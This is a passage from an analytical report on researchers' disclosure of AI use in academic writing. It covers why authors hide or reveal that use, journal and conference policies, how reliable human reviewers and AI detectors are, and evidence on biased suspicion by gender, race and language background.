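3. The average falls to $3,000, and the owner of the $4,000 car does the same.
4. Only the $2,000 car has no report, and its owner's silence tells buyers what it is worth.

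If research worked like this, authors who had used no AI would prove it first, and those who had used it only for grammar would follow. Eventually only papers written almost entirely by AI would lack a disclosure statement, and journals wouldn't need to require one.

The argument fails because authors can't prove that they didn't use AI. Anyone can claim to have used none, including someone whose chatbot wrote the whole paper. If readers rewarded that claim, everybody would make it and it would soon mean nothing. In the experiments on creative writing and health messages, readers gave little or no reward for it. Only 1.4% of the applied linguistics articles declared that their authors had not used AI. A saved history of drafts helps a little, but an author can retype a chatbot's paragraphs.

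Readers can believe statements that harm an author more easily than statements that would help her, while the opposite is true in the car market.

The ICLR authors who listed what they had not used AI for wanted to separate themselves from heavier users. Ninety-five submissions included the same statement that a language model had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. This may be true of many of those papers, but heavy users could copy the statement just as easily, so a reader learns little from it.

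### Rules and tools that could change the decision

A compulsory section lowers D, because an author no longer stands out by having a statement. It also raises E, because an author who wants to hide her AI use now has to write something false, and colleagues are less likely to forgive a lie than an omission. It doesn't change q. The likely result is that fewer authors say nothing and more understate what AI did. Some of the statements that Leysen and colleagues found at ICLR are vague enough to allow this, such as one that mentioned only "research development".

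Outright bans on AI-generated text discourage disclosure, because an author who admits to breaking one can expect her paper to be rejected. In 2025, AIES, a conference on AI ethics, prohibited text generated by language models, according to Li.

Harsher penalties alone do little to encourage disclosure when hidden AI use is very unlikely to be exposed. If disclosing sets a researcher back by the equivalent of 0.04 of a paper and the chance of exposure is one in a thousand, exposure would have to set her back by more than 40 papers before disclosing became the better choice. Heavy penalties also discourage researchers from correcting the record when they later realise they should have disclosed something.

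Guidance for reviewers aims at D. Besides a rule against penalising disclosure, Li proposes telling reviewers to read a disclosure statement as evidence of the author's integrity, and letting authors complain if they think the statement led to an unfair review. None of the ten organisations he studied has such a complaints channel. It would be hard to use, since a reviewer who dislikes AI can always find another reason for a low score. Hiding the statement during review would protect the author better. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest doing this for language help, which reviewers hardly need to know about. If an agent ran the experiments, though, reviewers need to know because they may want to check those more closely.

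Structured forms address the more mundane reasons researchers don't disclose AI use. Ahmetoglu and her colleagues built DAISY, an online form that asks authors about their AI use at each stage and then writes the statement for them. In a study with 31 academic authors, statements made with DAISY were on average 127 characters longer than those written without it, and they covered more of the recommended content. The study didn't find that the form made authors less comfortable with disclosing, but a study this small could easily miss a modest change. Everyone in it had also agreed to write a statement, so it doesn't show that the form would persuade authors who otherwise wouldn't disclose. A fuller statement might even raise D by giving readers more to object to.

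Trattner (2026) proposes in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of which choices AI influenced, including the choice of what to study, so that others can check them. Researchers then wouldn't have to rely on memory when they disclose. The record would also supply a little of the proof that the unravelling argument requires, because a detailed log that matches the data and code is harder to invent than one sentence at the end of a paper. But the author still writes the log and can leave things out, and it would raise q only if somebody compared it with the work.

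PLOS has narrowed and clarified its disclosure rule. PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial on 2 December explaining recent updates to the publisher's AI policies for authors, reviewers and readers. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary from April, says a PLOS disclosure statement must name the tools, explain how the authors validated the output and identify the affected parts of the work. Many authors don't have to decide whether to disclose, because the exemption that Manusights describes covers correcting grammar or rephrasing for clarity. JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, also revised its rules in August 2026. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the new version explains when and how to disclose particular uses and why some uses are forbidden.

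Exempting language help means fewer authors have to disclose, but it may raise D for those who do. When every user of AI has to disclose, most statements describe editing, so readers have little reason to think less of an author who includes one. Once editing is exempt, the remaining statements all describe something more substantial.

### Detailed disclosure in mathematics

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to demand much more disclosure of AI use. His *On AI Disclosures* (2026) describes serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. He could recognise half of these immediately. The rest took more work to identify,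 and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty.

Referees can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, but their time is limited. SODA's committee promises to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. A referee who knows that a language model wrote the proofs in an appendix can check those first. Disclosure also helps readers decide how much credit the authors deserve, which they can't tell from the correctness of a proof.

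SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer considers the rule too vague to have been useful. Authors who broke it wasted a lot of reviewers' time and were rarely punished, and only a few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to help. Detection was not the main problem, because he could spot many of the offenders. They had almost nothing to lose if caught, since submissions were anonymous and even exposure did little to their reputations.

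His own essay begins with the kind of statement he has in mind. It names the model and lists what he used it for, including finding examples and legal precedents, recalling words from their definitions and helping with the bibliography. It adds that he wrote all the text himself.

Disclosure this detailed would mostly burden careful authors. They would have to keep track of AI use over months of work and then describe it to referees who have just read many bad AI papers. Those referees may conclude that heavy AI use means a bad paper. Kretschmer's 12 papers can't establish that, since good papers in the same batch may have relied on AI just as much without attracting his attention. Referees could distrust an author with a sound proof and an honest account of how she found it because other people were careless.

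The worst offenders have little to lose. One team told the committee that a language model had generated its entire submission and that none of them had read it. They wanted to see whether such a paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their system on the reviews. A longer form would not have stopped them, but a false answer on it would have given the committee a clear reason to reject the paper without review. Kretschmer does not expect disclosure to solve the whole problem, but he was surprised by how many colleagues oppose it.

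## Suspicion and penalties by gender, race, age and language

Writers who don't disclose AI use can still lose standing if readers suspect it, as can writers who never used AI. Readers judge mostly from the text and what they know or assume about the writer, so their mistakes may harm some people more than others.

Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, tested whether experienced reviewers can tell who wrote a passage. They recruited 17 people who had reviewed for leading conferences on human-computer interaction and showed each of them three versions of two abstracts. The first version was the original, written before ChatGPT. The second was a paraphrase of the original by Google's Gemini, and the third was generated by Gemini using the paper's introduction and conclusion. The reviewers rated AI's part in each version from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely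 AI).

The human abstracts averaged 4.44 and the generated ones 5.12, so reviewers did about as well as they would have by answering 5 every time. The paraphrased abstracts averaged only 2.74, so they seemed more human than the human-written ones. Reviewers also contradicted each other about which features gave AI away. But the AI text itself did no detectable harm, since their ratings of accuracy, reliability and clarity did not differ significantly between the versions.

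Hadan and colleagues studied only 17 reviewers. They admitted only people who had already encountered or suspected undisclosed AI use, and told them that any of the abstracts might involve AI, so these reviewers were probably more suspicious than most. Newer work with a larger group had a similar result, with the 69 machine-learning specialists in *LLM or Human?* guessing no better than chance. Kretschmer immediately recognised some AI-heavy conference papers, but those were whole papers with weak content.

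People seem much less suspicious of AI use when nobody mentions it. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read messages such as an emailed apology. Most of those told nothing about the source never considered that AI might have written the message, even if they used AI for writing themselves. Reviewers who have just read a conference's AI policy are probably more alert to the possibility.

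### Who comes under suspicion

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, ran three preregistered experiments on whether readers suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Each American participant saw four invented freelancers, each with a name, a photo and a press release. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers made half of them sound like a chatbot by using wordier sentences and rarer words, changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers", for example. Participants said whether they thought AI had produced the text.

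| Freelancers compared | Participants | Share whose text readers attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 334 | 42.2% and 35.3% |
| White men and Black men | 334 | 40.2% and 37.2% |
| Men presented as East Asian and as white American | 272 | 42.0% and 35.1% |

All of these suspicions were wrong. The question must have encouraged some of them, but it was the same for every freelancer, so it can't explain the differences between groups.

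The gap between white and Black men could easily be due to chance. The other two gaps were statistically significant (p = 0.037 for gender and about 0.03 for nationality), but neither would remain so after a strict correction for three comparisons. The evidence on gender is stronger than its p-value alone suggests, because the gap appeared in the wordier texts and not in the plain ones, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

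The nationality gap was no longer statistically significant when Kadoma and colleagues accounted for writing style. The likely reason is either that the larger model estimated the gap less precisely or that the gap was never real. Style is a less likely explanation because every participant saw both groups in both styles.

Readers may suspect men more because they think men are keener on technology, a belief with some truth to it. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), among people worried about AI's effects on mental health, 14% of the women and 33% of the men often used generative AI for personal purposes. Among people who could explain what AI is, the shares were 18% and 23%. East Asian names might suggest technical skill or a need for help with English, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

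Once readers suspected AI, they treated all the groups alike. Their stated likelihood of hiring a freelancer fell from roughly 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text to about 40 when they were sure it was AI. Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, because a reader who finds a press release dull may conclude that a chatbot wrote it. Even if suspicion caused all 35 points, a group suspected seven percentage points more often would lose only about two and a half points on average, though an individual whom a reader wrongly suspects would lose far more.

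### What AI detectors get wrong

Universities and publishers can use detection software instead of guessing. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors often labelled English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), those detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. The detection company Turnitin replied that it saw a significant gap only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

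That result is out of date, though people still repeat it as a general fact about detectors. Detectors now differ widely in how often they flag human writing by non-native English speakers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts these speakers wrote from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of the manuscripts, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged fewer than 1%.

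Park and colleagues also had versions of the same manuscripts in which a professional editor had corrected the English, giving 135,389 pairs up to 2025. In the older manuscripts, editing reduced false alarms from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector, MAGE, but raised them from 25.2% to 31.6% for another, Fast-DetectGPT. Human editing should hardly matter if detectors responded only to who wrote a text. An author who pays for help with her English may therefore be more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses.

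The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. None were by native speakers, so the study can't show whether detectors treat native and non-native speakers differently. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't prove that a detector is good, since one that never flags anything has a rate of zero. The 13 detectors did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, three of the best-known commercial products, so the worst rates are weak evidence about those products.

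The false-alarm rate matters so much because most of the authors being checked may be innocent. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers contain AI text and that a detector catches 18 of them. If it also flags a quarter of the other 80, it wrongly flags 20 papers, more than the 18 it correctly catches. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would usually flag none of those 80.

The direction of the language bias also varies. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. Researchers have paid less attention to other groups. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for seven kinds of bias, including age, dialect and demographics, describes research on the subject as sparse. The evidence that readers and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is still anecdotal.

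### Reviewers who listen for an accent

Even without software, a reviewer may associate AI with foreign authors. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed how reviewers criticised the clarity of writing in almost 80,000 ICLR reviews. They found a bias against authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken, and it changed little after ChatGPT's release. The study was observational, so some of the criticism may have been fair. But a tool that fixes grammar should have noticeably reduced fair criticism.

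Interviews with 14 conference participants suggest why it did not. Reviewers associated certain features of writing with certain language backgrounds, and those backgrounds with the quality of the science. Stanford HAI's *How language bias persists in scientific publishing despite AI tools* adds that reviewers may now use signs of AI help to guess an author's country of origin. Awkward English and chatbot English can therefore both lead a reviewer to infer an author's background and judge the science by it, even at a conference that hides authors' names.

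An ecologist or physicist with perfect English can also be suspected of using AI. In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), a researcher describes how peer reviewers took her writing for ChatGPT's. The journal allowed authors to use ChatGPT if they disclosed it, so the suspicion also implied that she had hidden her use of it. A senior editor, who had not expected her to be so offended, forwarded wording changes that might make her sound less like a chatbot. She concluded that ChatGPT "could now control my language".

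### The composer and the physics paper

Brandon Yates, who composes music for an animated series, has no formal training in physics. In June 2026 the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics* published his paper on general relativity. A day later, a physicist who wanted to stay anonymous complained to the journal that someone with his background had probably produced it with "an aggressive, AI-assisted workflow". In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (Yates, 2026), published in October, Yates says a Retraction Watch report on the dispute "largely exonerated" his work.

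According to Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026), the journal found no evidence of improper AI use in the paper but could not rule it out with certainty. An editor still called the author's lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious". Eric Poisson, the physicist whose lectures inspired the paper, saw no sign of major AI involvement and considered the paper an unobjectionable, routine exercise without much novelty.

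Yates had used AI, but by his account only for academic phrasing, formatting and help with a script that checked the mathematics. He told Retraction Watch in August that the journal's rules allowed this, and acknowledged in October that he had not declared it. He said that he did not know the norms, that the submission form had no field for AI use, and that the instructions were several pages away on the publisher's website. The complaint was right that AI had helped, but the more serious charge, that AI had done the research, remains unproven.

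Yates also writes that the dispute was about who he was, never about whether the paper was correct. The complaint, as Retraction Watch quotes it, supports this. Its inference has some basis, because few self-taught musicians could write such a paper alone. But it applies to every outsider, including those who could, and outsiders have no colleagues or earlier papers to vouch for them. A professor of physics could have used AI in the same way without attracting a complaint.

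Established researchers come under suspicion too, usually because of something in the text. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, faced allegations that her recent book contained invented references and other signs of AI use. She denied fabricating references and blamed ordinary editing mistakes. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

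### Does disclosure cost some groups more?

A rule that everyone must disclose AI help would affect people unequally if disclosure harms the reputations of women or Black authors more than those of white men. Cheong and colleagues tested this with 1,970 people, who each read the same human-written health article, with its author presented as Asian, Black or white, and as a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Half of the versions included a line saying that AI tools had assisted. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the drop did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender.

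The design hid its purpose well, since only 1.1% of participants guessed that it concerned demographic bias. It was less good at ruling out unequal penalties, because the average penalty was so small (a d of about 0.1, by a rough conversion) that even a penalty twice as large for women as for men would probably have gone undetected. Only 52.7% of participants could later recall the author's race and gender and whether there was an AI line, which would make a real difference even harder to detect.

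Two AI raters gave a different result. Without the AI line, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.137 points higher for Black authors than for Asian ones, and Qwen2.5-7B rated it 0.133 points higher for women than for men. With the line, these preferences largely disappeared. Disclosure therefore lowered the favoured authors' ratings more, but only to the level of the others. Cheong and colleagues suspect that fairness training had overcorrected the models and that the correction was fragile. Both models are now old. Leysen and colleagues tested newer AI reviewers, but on anonymous conference papers, so their results can't show whether such preferences persist.

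A widely reported British test seems to show a much larger gap among people. Zehra Chatoo, a former strategist at Meta, had AI write one résumé and presented it under two names, Emily Clarke and James Clarke. Her think tank, Code For Good Now, surveyed 1,000 British adults and is the only sponsor named in Pringle (2026), *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*. Participants knew that AI had helped with the résumé. Those who saw Emily's name were 22% more likely to question whether the candidate was trustworthy and twice as likely to doubt her competence than those who saw James's. One participant wrote that Emily "can't even write a CV herself", while another thought James "just needed a bit of help".

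The test has no version of the résumé without AI, so it can't rule out that people would have trusted Emily less than James anyway because of ordinary sexism. To find an unequal penalty for AI use, you have to measure how much trust each candidate loses when AI is involved. That takes four groups instead of two, with and without AI for each candidate.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without the figures behind them. With 500 people per résumé, a rise in distrust from 9% to 11% could easily be chance, while a rise from 40% to 49% would be convincing, yet both are increases of about 22%. The most striking result is that 3.5 times as many Gen Z men called Emily's résumé weak, but this may reflect the answers of only a few people. If Gen Z men made up a tenth of the sample, about 50 of them saw each name, and the result would require only seven to call Emily's résumé weak and two to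 say the same of the other. Chatoo campaigns on this subject and argues that people wrongly treat the gap in AI adoption as something for women to fix in themselves. She may be right, but her test is weak evidence for that view.

### How AI use could confirm a stereotype

Dupree and Liang give a reason to expect unequal penalties. People who fear that others will look down on them may use AI to avoid mistakes, for example by having it check an important email. People tend to picture AI users as prosperous, white, male and young, so readers who know or suspect that such a person used AI see nothing odd in it. When the user belongs to a group that readers already think less capable, the same act looks like an attempt to cover up a weakness. Readers then doubt the user more, which increases the pressure on that person to use AI again.

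Ordinary inference about ability can produce the same result without any special hostility to women or minorities who use AI. In the earlier illustration, able authors write good papers 80% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with AI, while other authors do so 20% and 70% of the time. A reader applying these rates might start out 70% sure that a man is able but only 50% sure that a woman is, and then receive a good paper from each.

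| Reader's belief beforehand | After a good unaided paper | After a good paper written with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure that the author is able | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 50% sure that the author is able | 80% | 56% | 24 points |

The reader applies the same rule to both authors, but the woman loses more by using AI. Strong unaided work had narrowed the gap between them from 20 points to 10, and using AI widens it again. If unequal penalties arise this way, they should appear where readers already doubt one group's ability, and those readers should also rate that group somewhat lower for unaided work.

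Dupree and Liang's comment contains no new data, and the evidence on suspicion only partly supports it. They cite a 2024 Common Sense survey as evidence that Black students face false accusations of AI plagiarism at more than double the rate for white students. Kadoma and colleagues found no such gap between Black and white freelancers, but found more suspicion of men than of women. A teacher may have a low opinion of a student's ability before reading the essay, whereas the freelancers' readers had only a name and a photo. However, the experiment held the press releases constant, which a survey can't do with students' essays.

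The stereotype that AI users are white men can also help or hurt a white man, because it may make his AI use seem normal but may make readers quicker to suspect it. The group that is suspected more often is not necessarily the group that loses more when the suspicion is confirmed.

Dupree and Liang advise people to keep chat transcripts and earlier versions of their work in case somebody questions it. They would prefer organisations to make such records routine for everyone and to check that managers don't demand proof only from certain people. Otherwise, most of the record-keeping falls on those who already face the most doubt.

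### Why the studies disagree

Among disclosure experiments that compare work with and without AI, the clearest sign of an unequal penalty comes from the Chinese technology company, where women lost more than men. Cheong and colleagues found no reliable difference, and neither did the experiments on office workers and doctors, which varied age as well as gender. Four things could explain why these results differ.

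Software engineering is a mostly male field, where reviewers may doubt a woman's ability before they read her code. Readers of a health news article have less reason to doubt a woman, and male and female doctors alike hold a licence that shows they are qualified. From the table above, we would then expect a clear gender difference among engineers and little or none elsewhere.

The penalty also depends on who is judging. At the Chinese company, men who had not adopted AI were the harshest towards women who had. In a sample of the general public, the average can hide such a group because it includes more lenient people. The judge's age may matter more than the author's. Chatoo's harshest critics were young men, and younger adults also reacted more strongly to doctors who used AI, but neither result comes from a planned and well-powered comparison.

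Studies that differ only in sample size can appear to disagree. Detecting a difference in penalty between two equally sized groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average penalty of the same size, because each group's penalty is estimated from half the data and the errors of both estimates add up. If the difference is half as large as the average penalty, it takes 16 times as many. By this reasoning, Cheong and colleagues had about an even chance of detecting a gap between men and women as wide as the one among the Chinese engineers, so their result is compatible with either no gap or a fairly large one.

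The gap at the Chinese company could also be partly due to chance. Only a larger experiment of the same kind, in workplaces with different shares of women, could show whether the disagreement comes from the setting or from chance.

Authors who write research papers in a second language have more reason to use AI for their English. If they disclose it more often than native speakers do, they will be penalized more often, even if the penalty is the same for everyone. A reviewer who associates AI use with foreign authors may also penalize them more heavily. Rules that exempt language help from disclosure protect these authors from the penalty for admitting it, but not from a reviewer who thinks the prose sounds like a chatbot.
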